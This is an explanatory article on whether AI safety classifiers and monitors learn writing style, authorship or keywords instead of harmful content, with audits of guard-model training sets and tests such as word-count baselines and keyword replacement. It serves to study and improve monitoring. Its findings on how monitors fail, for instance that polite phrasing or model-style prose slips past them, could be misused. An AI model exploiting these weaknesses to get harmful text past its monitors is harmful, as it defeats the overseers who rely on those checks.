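# Do safety classifiers learn writing style instead of harmful content?

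## What safety classifiers do and how they could learn style

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, or gives it a harm score. Online platforms use them to screen posts, and AI companies use them to screen prompts to language models and the models' responses. Developers train most safety classifiers on labelled examples, from which the classifier learns to distinguish harmful texts from the rest. This training doesn't ensure that the classifier relies on the harmful content itself. If the harmful examples also share a writing style, the classifier can get many of the labels right by detecting that style, and it may then fail on text in a different style, such as text from a language model.

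Most classifiers give each text a score, and whoever runs the classifier picks the threshold above which a text is flagged as harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes two tasks that a classifier monitoring a chatbot can do. Prompt moderation means classifying whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation means classifying whether the reply is unsafe given the request. Response moderation needs both texts because a reply like "yes, two spoonfuls" can be fine or dangerous depending on the question. For either task, the usual classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of the label y given the text x. Using any property of x that helps predict y lowers the training error, even if that property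 is unrelated to harm.

### The main kinds of classifier

The oldest kind of safety classifier still in wide use is the fine-tuned toxicity model. Developers train a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, further on labelled posts. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) gives "hateful" and "insulting" as typical labels. These models suit comment sections and social media, where texts are short and the main worry is how people treat one another.

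Guard models are larger, and developers build them to check the prompts sent to a language model or the responses it gives. Meta's Llama Guard established the usual method, which is to take a language model that already follows instructions, give it a list of risk categories, and train it to classify prompts and responses against that list. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several successors. WildGuard checks for malicious intent in the request and danger in the response, and also estimates how often a model refuses. BeaverDam checks prompt-and-response pairs against 14 categories of harm. A guard can be placed in front of the main model. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a recent open guard, the system can then allow, block, log, reroute or escalate the request based on the guard's classification.

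Researchers also use guard models to count how often a language model produces harmful output, so the guard models' errors end up in published results. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), Llama Guard flagged more outputs as unsafe in some tests after the researchers applied a method meant to make a model safer. They suspect that the method replaced flat refusals with discussion of the topic and that Llama Guard reacted to the change in style, but without human annotation they could not rule out that the outputs had become more harmful.

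A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the model they monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, and that the ones that read text can add considerable delay and computation. A probe can also score every token while the model is still writing. Used alone, probes are less accurate than classifiers built from whole language models, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), so developers often pair the two and use the larger one for a second check.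 Training on activations doesn't prevent a probe from learning style, because a language model has to track a text's style in order to continue it, so the style should be in the activations too.

The last kind, the LLM judge, is a general language model prompted to say whether a text is harmful. It needs no harm-specific training. *Prefix Probing* (2025) uses one to measure how well a model can recognise unsafe questions. Judges are useful for grading experiments and for second opinions. Because they aren't trained on a particular set of harm labels, they have less chance to pick up the quirks of one. *False Sense of Security* (2025) offers some support for this. Its probes did poorly on unfamiliar data, while three models of the same families, when asked directly, classified both benign and malicious texts with high accuracy. This suggests that the models could recognise harmful content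 but the probes had learned something easier.

### Style, content and shortcuts

Writing style is a text's register (how formal or casual it is), spelling, sentence structure, formatting and stock phrases, while content is what the text says. For example, "yo how do i get on my neighbors wifi without him knowing lol" and "Could you explain how to join my neighbour's wireless network without his knowledge?" make the same request in different styles. They should get the same label, whether or not the request is harmful under the policy. But if most harmful examples in a training set are written like the first version and most harmless ones like the second, lower-case letters and "lol" predict the label.

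A style cue is any feature of writing style that a classifier uses to predict the label. It is an authorship cue if it reveals whether a person or a model wrote the text, or which model did. Style cues would be shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but do not make a text harmful, and that stop predicting the label elsewhere.

Classifiers can learn style cues. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite restaurant reviews and short emotional comments in a formal or casual register. They arranged the training set so that the formal version became more likely as the rating or emotion label increased. They then trained BERT on this set and tested it on data with the same arrangement and on data with the arrangement reversed. Reversing it cut accuracy from 89% to 30% on the emotion data and from 61% to 42% on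 the reviews. When they used imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway instead of formal and casual registers, accuracy on the emotion data fell from 74% to 19%. That is worse than guessing at random among the four emotions, so BERT was following the style cue even when it conflicted with the meaning. Larger language models were not reliably more robust. None of these data concern harm, and the planted link was as strong as the design allowed. The experiment shows that classifiers will use a style shortcut when one is available, but not how often real safety data contain one.

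Style is also easy to confuse with other cues a classifier might learn. Zhou and colleagues distinguish style from the occurrence of particular words. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool for finding shortcuts and sorts the candidates into lexical, structural and relational patterns. For safety classifiers, it helps to distinguish four cues.

| Cue | How it gets into the training set | A text that exposes it |
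| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword | "Kill" appears mostly in harmful examples | A question about how to kill a computer process |
| Dataset formatting | One source supplies most harmful examples and wraps each in the same template | The same request without the template |
| Register | Harmful examples are slangy, harmless ones polite | A harmful request in polite prose |
| Authorship | One model wrote most of the harmless examples | A harmful text from that model |

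Keywords are closer to content than to style, and guard developers complain about them most. The *HaloGuard 1.0* report notes that words associated with weapons and fraud also appear in journalism, teaching and legal work, so a guard that relies on them will block legitimate users. The report also describes a problem that belongs in the formatting row. If developers add other languages to a dataset only to disguise attacks, the guard learns to treat the language itself as a sign of harm.

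Register and authorship overlap because language models write politely and spell well unless asked to do otherwise. But they can vary separately, since a model can write slang on request and many people write formally. A classifier that flags "kill a process" as harmful is relying too much on a keyword, and it might still classify text from language models correctly.

### Two routes to the fault

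In the first route, people wrote every training text. Because authorship is the same in every example, it cannot help the classifier separate the classes. The classifier can still learn the style that goes with harm when people write it, such as slang, insults and misspelling.

Suppose 80% of the harmful training texts contain slang or insults, and 10% of the harmless ones do. A classifier that flags texts only for slang or insults would have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, well above chance. If a language model uses slang or insults in 5% of its harmful texts and 1% of its harmless ones, the same classifier's recall on those texts drops to 5% and its false positive rate to 1%. Real classifiers combine many cues, including some that do indicate harm, so their recall should fall much less, but the pattern to look for is the same, missed harm together with few false alarms.

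This route depends on rough language being rarer in model output, and there is some evidence that it is. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six language models about the first 500 words of thousands of English texts and compared each model's continuation with the human one. The models tuned to follow instructions used certain obscenities more than 100 times less often than people did. But these were ordinary texts, such as news, fiction and podcast transcripts, and a model coaxed into writing abuse may swear as freely as people do. So the route looks more plausible for fraud or dangerous instructions, which a model can write in its usual polite style, than for insults.

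In the second route, the training data come from several authors and one of them supplies most of one class, so any habit of that author predicts the label. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a case of this in datasets for training guard models. The datasets' builders took harmless responses from aligned language models, which refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from unaligned ones. Refusal phrases therefore appear almost only under the harmless label, even though a response can open with an apology and then give dangerous instructions. Refusals are the easiest habit to notice, but any other difference between the two groups' prose would also have predicted the label.

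The classifier's errors depend on who wrote the harmful and harmless training examples. If a language model wrote most of the harmless ones, the classifier learns to treat that model's style as a sign of safety and will miss harmful texts the model writes. If people wrote the harmless examples and a model wrote the harmful ones, the classifier will flag harmless text from the model as harmful.

The second route is hard to dismiss because developers increasingly train classifiers on synthetic data. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform in style, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it is and leaves the training data unlike real traffic. HaloGuard's developers therefore model their synthetic prompts on the register of real ones. For every harmful subcategory, they also generate harmless prompts on the same topic with the same vocabulary.

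### Can anyone tell human and model text apart by style?

Both routes require model text to differ in style from human text, or at least one model's text to differ from another's. Otherwise, a classifier would have no stylistic cue to learn and would face no shift in style that could make it less accurate.

In the cleanest test, *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations* (2024), Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues trained a network to turn a handful of documents into a vector, using Reddit comments by five million people. Training moved vectors closer together if the same person had written the comments at different times, and further apart if different people had written them. A person's writing habits mostly stay the same over months while their topics change, so the vector should record style. The training data included no machine-generated text. The researchers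 then took a small sample of text from one language model and ranked other texts by how close their vectors were to the sample's.

They scored the ranking only at thresholds where at most 1% of human texts were falsely flagged, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With ten short documents at a time, the style vectors scored 0.958, while a standard network for representing meaning scored 0.716. Style was therefore much more useful than content for detecting machine text, although content helped a little. This was true even though some of the test data came from prompts that told the models to imitate a particular human review. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama-2 and others from the same period.

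In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a detector on the idea that language models write more alike than people do. One version trains an encoder φ to bring machine texts close to a central point c, by minimising the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖², and treats any text far from c as human. On a collection with text from 27 language models, a randomly chosen machine text scored as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one 98.3% of the time. At the threshold that gives 95% recall, the false positive rate was 8.9%. A related encoder placed two machine texts 0.30 apart on average, two human texts 0.47 apart, and a human and a machine text 1.60 apart.

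This is weaker evidence about style than the Reddit experiment, because the training also used labelled human texts and the encoder could use content. But a tight cluster is easy to learn, so if one model wrote most of the examples in one class, a safety classifier could learn to recognise that model's texts instead of harmful content.

The differences also appear in grammar. Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 features, such as passive verbs and nouns formed from verbs, and trained a classifier on the counts to identify which of seven sources (people or one of the six models) wrote a passage. It misclassified only 4.2% of model texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as a model's. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances") at two to five times the human rate, while the untuned versions of Llama 3 were closer to people. Training a model to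 be an assistant apparently gives it a distinctive style, but models share that style only partly, since accuracy dropped a good deal when the researchers moved to scientific abstracts from a different model.

These models are all old now, and judging by simple counts, newer models' writing is somewhat harder to tell from human writing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, fitted a logistic regression to 14 features of style. It separated human from machine text with 91.7% accuracy across eight open models, mostly because machine text has a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of words. Accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, where chance would give 50%. Human text that a model had only edited stayed close to the original on these measures.

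Better detectors still distinguish human from machine writing almost every time. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors, and the best one, Pangram, had error rates near zero. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked current language models who had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and mislabeled only one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram, whose maker employs one of the paper's authors, did equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 also named the correct lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of texts from eight other labs' models.

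Some of the clues the models cited are purely stylistic, such as GPT's missing serial commas and the spaces around Claude's dashes. Others involve content, such as Gemini's invented quotations, so these figures are an upper limit on what style alone reveals. The result about labs is the more worrying one for the second route, because it means that a dataset written entirely by two models can still contain an authorship cue.

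A determined writer can hide the differences between model and human text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors caught fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts after a further rewrite designed to make them look human. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to such tools on other texts, so the outcome seems to depend a lot on the tool and the material. Safety classifiers mostly process undisguised model text, where these differences remain. But unlike a detector, which is trained to identify authorship, a safety classifier will learn to do so only if authorship helped it predict its own training labels.

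### When tone is part of the harm

Safety classifiers should sometimes respond to style, because some harm consists partly of style. "You've broken the spreadsheet again, you useless muppet" is ruder than "the spreadsheet has a new error in it", and a toxicity model should detect the difference. Guard models also cover harms that depend much less on style. The taxonomy in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) lists toxic language and hate speech alongside fraud, cyberattacks and the leaking of private information. Tone matters a great deal for toxic language and hate speech but hardly at all for the other categories, since a polite request for somebody's bank password is still fraud.

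Whether a style cue is legitimate depends on the category. A cue is legitimate if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the correct label. The spreadsheet remark stops being abusive when the insult is removed, so the insult is a proper reason to flag it. An abusive message is just as abusive after its spelling is corrected, so misspelling is a shortcut even for a toxicity model. Authorship almost never passes this test, because a threatening message is still a threat no matter who or what wrote it.

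Rough language is often what makes a remark hateful, but Llama Guard's hate speech category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for protected characteristics, and people can do that in measured, grammatical prose. A classifier can reasonably treat slurs as evidence of hate speech, but it makes a mistake when it takes their absence to mean that a text is harmless.

Requests are hard to label when tone is evidence of intent. Someone who asks how to find a former colleague's address may want to send a card, but a sensible moderator would worry more if the same question were written in a rage. The anger arguably changes the correct label, and reasonable annotators will disagree about it. Until the policy specifies the label, there is no fact about whether a classifier that reacts to the anger is relying on a shortcut or correctly using evidence of intent.

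## Checking who wrote the harmful and the harmless training examples

Before training or running any model, anyone who has a training set and knows where its texts came from can check whether authorship predicts the label. The check takes two tables of counts. The first shows the number of texts by label and author, with one column for people, one for each named model and one for texts of unknown origin. The second shows the number by label and by the person or model that assigned the label.

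Suppose a training set has 5,000 harmful texts and 5,000 harmless ones, and a single model wrote all the machine text.

| | Written by people | Written by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 1,500 | 3,500 |

Guessing from authorship alone, with "harmful" for people and "harmless" for the model, gets 4,500 + 3,500 = 8,000 texts right, which is 80%, compared with 50% by chance. With more authors, the best guess for each text is its author's most common label. The accuracy is then (1/N) Σ max(hₐ, sₐ), where hₐ and sₐ are the numbers of harmful and harmless texts by author a, and N is the total number of texts. The baseline is the share of the larger class, because always guessing that class requires no knowledge of authors.

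A classifier that reads the texts should beat 80%, but the imbalance can still distort how it weighs the content. In this example, people wrote 90% of the harmful texts and 30% of the harmless ones, so human authorship multiplies the odds of harm by 3. The model wrote 10% and 70%, so its authorship divides them by 7. Suppose a text's content alone would justify 4 to 1 odds of harm, or 80%. If content and authorship are independent evidence, the best prediction on this training set is 12 to 1 (92%) when a person wrote the text and 4 to 7 (36%) when the model did. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags the text only if a person wrote it. This adjustment is correct on the training data but a mistake in a monitor that reads only the model's output, because every text there has the same author.

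### Who wrote the main training sets

People wrote both the harmful and the harmless examples in the older toxicity datasets. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) describes the Jigsaw data as human-written Wikipedia comments. Several hate speech corpora come from Twitter, and the largest of these listed in *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) has 80,000 posts. Some of the accounts may have been bots, so the authorship of the tweets is strictly unknown, but bots of that period rarely wrote like a modern language model. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains prompts that users typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, which are closer to what a guard model reads than comments or tweets are.

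Knowing only who wrote an example doesn't help predict its label in any of these datasets. A classifier can still learn the crude style of people's harmful texts, and some of the datasets contain many texts in that style. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that only 26% and 30% of the posts in two of the Twitter corpora are free of swearwords and slurs.

GPT-3 wrote all 274,186 of ToxiGen's statements about minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, so a classifier trained on them can't use authorship to tell the two apart either.

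Datasets for guard models mix authors more. The best documented is WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, because *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how many prompts with each label came from each source. The table below totals these figures, counting each prompt once and leaving out 1,167 prompts that are not split by label. Jailbreak attempts are prompts that try to trick a model into answering.

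| Author of the prompt | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3,074 | 8,305 |
| Models, direct requests | 16,513 | 6,017 |
| Models, jailbreak attempts | 15,778 | 15,750 |

Guessing "harmful" for prompts written by models and "harmless" for prompts written by people is right 62% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "harmful". The cue is weak only because the synthetic jailbreak attempts are split so evenly between harmful and harmless. Without them, the same rule is right 73% of the time, compared with 58%. The cue is also the reverse of the one in the invented example, so a guard that learned it would flag too many harmless prompts from models and miss too many harmful prompts from people.

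The responses in WildGuardMix are harder to audit because Rao and colleagues don't report how many responses with each label came from each model. They name eight models that wrote most of the responses, each instructed to refuse or to comply. Because GPT-4 is good at spotting and refusing harmful requests, it wrote the refusals and the harmless answers in one small group, while the other models wrote the answers that comply with harmful requests.

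In Aegis 2.0, a dataset from Nvidia, the harmful responses and the refusals also come from different models. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, generated 12,168 responses with Mistral-7B, an older model that complies with many harmful requests. They then used Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 refusals and labelled them all safe. Every unsafe response in the dataset therefore comes from Mistral, and any response in Gemma's style is labelled safe. For *X-Guard*, a multilingual guard, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) likewise used a version of Llama without its safety training to write harmful responses.

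The imbalance in Aegis 2.0 did not obviously hurt performance. Ghosh and colleagues trained their best guard with and without the refusals and measured its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Adding the refusals raised the score from 0.847 to 0.883 on one outside test of responses and lowered it from 0.771 to 0.757 on another. But both tests contain many refusals, so a guard that had only learned to treat refusals as safe would also do well on them.

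Developers can also create an imbalance while fixing another problem. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of small harm classifiers at IBM, several of which flagged too much harmless text in use. The team added news headlines as harmless examples, and early results were promising. But because all of these headlines are labeled harmless, their clipped style now predicts that label. Some benchmarks for prompt attacks have an extreme form of this imbalance, since they include whole datasets with only one class.

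Alternatively, models can write nearly all of the examples. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers rely on text that models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of guard models, describes a pool of 120,000 synthetic texts and 14,000 texts from a public set of conversations between people and an assistant. The synthetic texts were generated with Gemini by default. The developers reduced the pool to 15,000 texts, and three people rated each one. The report doesn't disclose how many of the human-written texts remained or which labels they received.

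| Dataset | Author of harmful texts | Author of harmless texts | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jigsaw, Twitter corpora | People | People | People |
| ToxicChat | People | People | People, plus an automatic filter for 4,668 harmless prompts |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | The kind of prompt given to GPT-3 |
| WildGuardMix (prompts) | 91% models | 72% models | Models, mainly GPT-4 |
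| Aegis 2.0 (responses) | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B | People for safe conversations, models for the rest |
| ShieldGemma | Mostly models, split undisclosed | Mostly models, split undisclosed | People |

### When models assign the labels

A classifier learns to reproduce a labeller's mistakes, even though it isn't told who labelled each text. If the mistakes correlate with a feature of the writing, the classifier learns to use that feature as a shortcut, even when each author wrote the same share of the harmful examples as of the harmless ones. If the same labeller marked the test set, the classifier's repeated mistakes are scored as correct.

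ToxicChat is a mild case. To save work, Lin and colleagues automatically labelled 4,668 prompts as harmless because Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave them very low scores. They labelled the rest by hand. About 7% of the whole dataset is labelled toxic, so the rate must be roughly 13% among the hand-labelled prompts and zero among the others. Measuring how accurately the group predicts the label would not reveal this link, since the best guess is "harmless" for both groups. When one class is rare, it is better to compare the rate of harm in each group. The filter probably did little damage, as it missed only one of 48 toxic prompts in a trial, but any toxic prompt it did miss trains the classifier to repeat Perspective's mistake.

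In Aegis 2.0, people labelled whole conversations. If they labelled a conversation safe, its response was labelled safe too. If they labelled it unsafe, three language models voted on whether the response itself was harmful, so every "unsafe" label on a response comes from models. This still worked much better than giving every response the label of its conversation. When Ghosh and colleagues tried that, the resulting guard classified responses no better than chance, because refusals of harmful requests were labelled harmful.

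However, the researchers had picked the three models because they agreed with WildGuard, which was trained largely on GPT-4's labels. Aegis 2.0 could therefore reflect a quirk of GPT-4 even though GPT-4 labelled nothing in it.

Upadhayay and Behzadan argue that a guard trained on one model's judgments takes on that model's bias, so they use five automatic judges and label a text unsafe if two of them agree that it is. They don't measure the bias, and using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

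The best evidence that language models may not label toxicity as people do comes from *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026). The study used 1.25 million news-site comments that crowd workers had already rated, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen2.5-7B the same question the raters had answered, and had five more models label a 5% sample. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you", "your" or a similar word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. An individual crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the comments in these two groups that the other raters considered non-toxic.

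All seven models had this bias. With each model's threshold set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, the models flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

Comments that use "you" a lot might just be ruder, so Yue and Vance tested the word's effect by editing comments. Changing "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread cut Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies that had no "you" raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. For example, Haiku flagged "You're lecturing a fence post" as toxic but not "They're lecturing a fence post".

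The edit changes who the remark is aimed at, so "you" is partly content, and nobody rated the edited versions. But the pattern was almost as strong in comments that no rater had objected to, where Haiku's flag rate rose from 8.3% to 42.9%. The raters' votes give little reason to think that Haiku was detecting toxicity they had missed.

A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would probably inherit the bias. About half of the harmless comments with four or more second-person words would be labelled toxic in its training set, so flagging such comments would lower its training error. This is an inference, because the experiments tested the labellers, not classifiers trained on their labels. Training on human labels doesn't rule out the problem either. Detoxify, an older classifier trained on Jigsaw data, flagged 2.6% of the non-toxic comments with no "you" and 8.4% of those with four or more.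 The ratio is similar to Haiku's, though both rates are much lower.

The effect also depends on the setting. Haiku flagged too many comments containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but "you" made no difference overall in conversations with chatbots, where most turns address the other party anyway. This cue is therefore a greater risk for comment filters than for guard models.

Checking a sample of model-made labels against human ones is sensible, but an overall agreement rate can miss errors tied to writing style. Rao and colleagues audited 500 items and found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 92% of prompt labels and 82% of labels for harmful responses. Those figures don't show whether the disagreements share a style. Yue and Vance compared four ways of prompting Haiku, and the one that agreed best with the crowd exaggerated a false trend in their results, in which toxicity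 appeared to rise deeper in a thread. A better audit would compare error rates across different kinds of wording, such as comments with and without "you", or slang and formal prose.

### What the count leaves open

An imbalance in who wrote the examples makes a shortcut available, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. Some kinds of harmful content may be easier for a large pretrained model to recognise than authorship. Of two classifiers trained on the invented dataset above, one could rely on the model's style and the other could judge content alone, and the table would be the same for both. The count can justify reweighting the data or testing the classifier more rigorously, but it can't show whether the classifier relies on style.

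Harmful and harmless examples can differ in style even when they have the same author. GPT-3 wrote both halves of ToxiGen by imitating examples. The toxic examples it imitated came at first from hate forums and Reddit, and the benign ones from blogs and news articles. Hartvigsen and colleagues then added the best of GPT-3's own output to both sets of examples. If GPT-3 copied the register of these examples along with their attitude, ToxiGen's two classes differ in style.

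Some texts have no recorded author. One of the four sources of prompts for Aegis 2.0 is a method for generating attacks with a language model, but the paper doesn't break down the prompts by source and label. Text that developers collect from the web today may also be written by a model without being labeled as such. When many texts have no recorded author, counting examples by author tells developers very little, and the only way to find out whether the two classes differ in style is to examine the texts themselves.

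## Testing against simple baselines and unseen datasets

Two checks can reveal shortcuts without any record of who wrote the texts. One compares the safety classifier with a much simpler model that uses only word counts. The other tests the classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Researchers have run both checks mainly on classifiers that read prompts, and many of these relied on alarming words, the phrasing of requests and the format of particular datasets.

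### Why a random split hides shortcuts

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled texts, training on most of them and testing on the rest. Both parts then contain texts from every source. If one source puts all its harmful texts in the same template, the template predicts the label as well in the test set as in training, and a classifier that relies on it gets a high score. Cross-validation repeats the split so that each text is used for testing once, but it has the same flaw.

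The flaw matters most when all the texts from a source have the same label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets for training classifiers to detect attacks on language models, and most contain only attacks or only harmless texts. One of the harmless datasets, for example, consists of office emails from Enron. A classifier that learned to treat such emails as harmless would do well on other emails from the same archive but might miss an attack sent by email.

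A random split can also put copies of the same request in both the training and test sets. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report this problem in their earlier experiments. The item numbers in some prompts also correlated with the label. They fixed the numbering and ran a new study that kept all exact copies of a request in the same set.

### Comparing the classifier with word counts

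The word-count check has three steps.

1. Turn each text into a list of numbers that records how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in it. Word pairs and short runs of characters also work.
2. Train a simple model on these counts, with the same training texts and labels that the safety classifier had. Logistic regression, for example, learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a text.
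3. Score the same test texts with both models and compare the results.

This comparison usually uses AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of about 0.5. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so a classifier with a high AUC can still do badly at the threshold its operator picked.

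If the simple model does about as well as the safety classifier, spotting words is enough to pass the test. The classifier may still be judging content, but its score isn't evidence of that.

The probes in *False Sense of Security* did not clearly outperform a simple baseline. The researchers paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset at a time and kept 20% of the texts for testing. The probes were over 98% accurate on nearly every pair. A naive Bayes model, which uses word counts to estimate how likely each label is, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

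Those datasets made the task easy, because their harmful and harmless prompts use different vocabulary. XSTest is harder because its 450 prompts use the same alarming words in both classes, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four language models and tested them on types of XSTest prompt not seen in training. The probes had learned something beyond vocabulary, since their AUCs were 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only model, which counted runs of three to five characters.

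The probes' advantage over the text-only model shrank on OR-Bench, a different benchmark whose harmless prompts also sound harmful. Their AUCs were 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only model. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes had apparently learned, in part, to detect wording that sounds harmful.

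Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result. On prompts from an outside source, their probes had AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-count model. They note that near-duplicates and cues to the source may remain in their data, but probes that only detected keywords probably wouldn't have had such a large lead. Probes can therefore do much better than word counts, but developers have to check whether their own probes do.

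A baseline can also use information other than words. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied probes for detecting malicious instructions planted in the material that a computer-using agent reads. For instructions planted as text, the probes had AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A baseline model had an AUC of 1.000 using only four numbers: the current step, the total number of steps, the prompt's length and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number shows which prompts were altered, because planting text always lengthens the prompt. No operator would have the clean version for comparison, so this model is useless as a detector, but its perfect score means that a model can pass the test without recognising anything malicious.

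A developer can test for style specifically by restricting the simple model to features that have little to do with the topic, such as punctuation, sentence length and words like "the" and "would". If that model predicts the harm label well, the two classes differ in style, and the classifier could use style as a shortcut. Tsatsos ran a minimal version of this test with a model whose only input was the number of characters in each prompt. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.508, which is close to chance.

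### Replacing the harm and removing the words

*False Sense of Security* tested what probes rely on by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new prompts were harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

GPT-4o then paraphrased some of the cleaned prompts to change their sentence structure. The probes' accuracy on these prompts rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned to associate the phrasing of the harmful datasets with harm.

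The experiment has two weaknesses. First, word-for-word replacement produces some odd prompts, which a probe might flag for their oddness. Second, the paraphrases changed the author as well as the phrasing. The harmless training examples in this test came from Alpaca, a set of instructions written by a language model, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may have resembled them partly because a model wrote both. Some of the recovery in accuracy could therefore come from the change of author, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of phrasing.

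The probes also reacted to trigger words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Unlike Tsatsos's probes, they had not been trained on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words.

Another way to test whether probes rely on particular words is to delete those words. In *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026), removing the most predictive words from the prompts cut the probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Out of 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probes gave the harmful prompt the higher score in fewer than 10. The scores still carried information because the ranking was reversed, and multiplying every score by −1 would turn an AUC of 0.10 into 0.90.

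A probe with no information left would have an AUC of about 0.5. So the remaining text still separated the classes well, but the probe ranked them in reverse. Li and colleagues make the same point in *Latent Safety Probes* about a more extreme case, where altering their probes' input activations drove the AUC almost to zero.

The deletion result confirms that the probes relied heavily on those words, but some of the words may have been legitimate evidence. Removing "bomb" from "how to make a bomb" leaves nothing harmful, so a good classifier should change its answer too. The study's other test is fairer because it pairs harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary and differ only in intent. It exposed further weaknesses in standard probes, and training on such pairs helped in a small pilot.

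*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) reports a milder effect for probes for sycophancy, bias and deliberate underperformance. Removing the text that revealed the behaviour lowered their AUC by 0.08 to 0.38.

### Keyword bias in guard models

Guard models learn keywords too. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked the words in WildGuard's training prompts by local mutual information, which measures how strongly a word w goes with a label y:

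LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is positive when the word makes the label more likely. The factor p(w, y), the probability of seeing the word and the label together, gives more weight to common words. Suppose half of all words come from harmless prompts, but 80% of the occurrences of "how" do. The logarithm is then log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. If occurrences of "how" in harmless prompts make up 2% of all words, its LMI is 0.02 × 0.47 = 0.0094. A rare word that occurs only in harmless prompts has a larger logarithm, 0.69, but if it makes up 0.01% of all words, its LMI is only 0.00007.

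The five strongest signs of a harmless prompt were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words linked to harmful prompts included "Write", "Create" and "Generate". So in WildGuard's training data, harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands. This difference in phrasing is closer to style than a word like "bomb" is.

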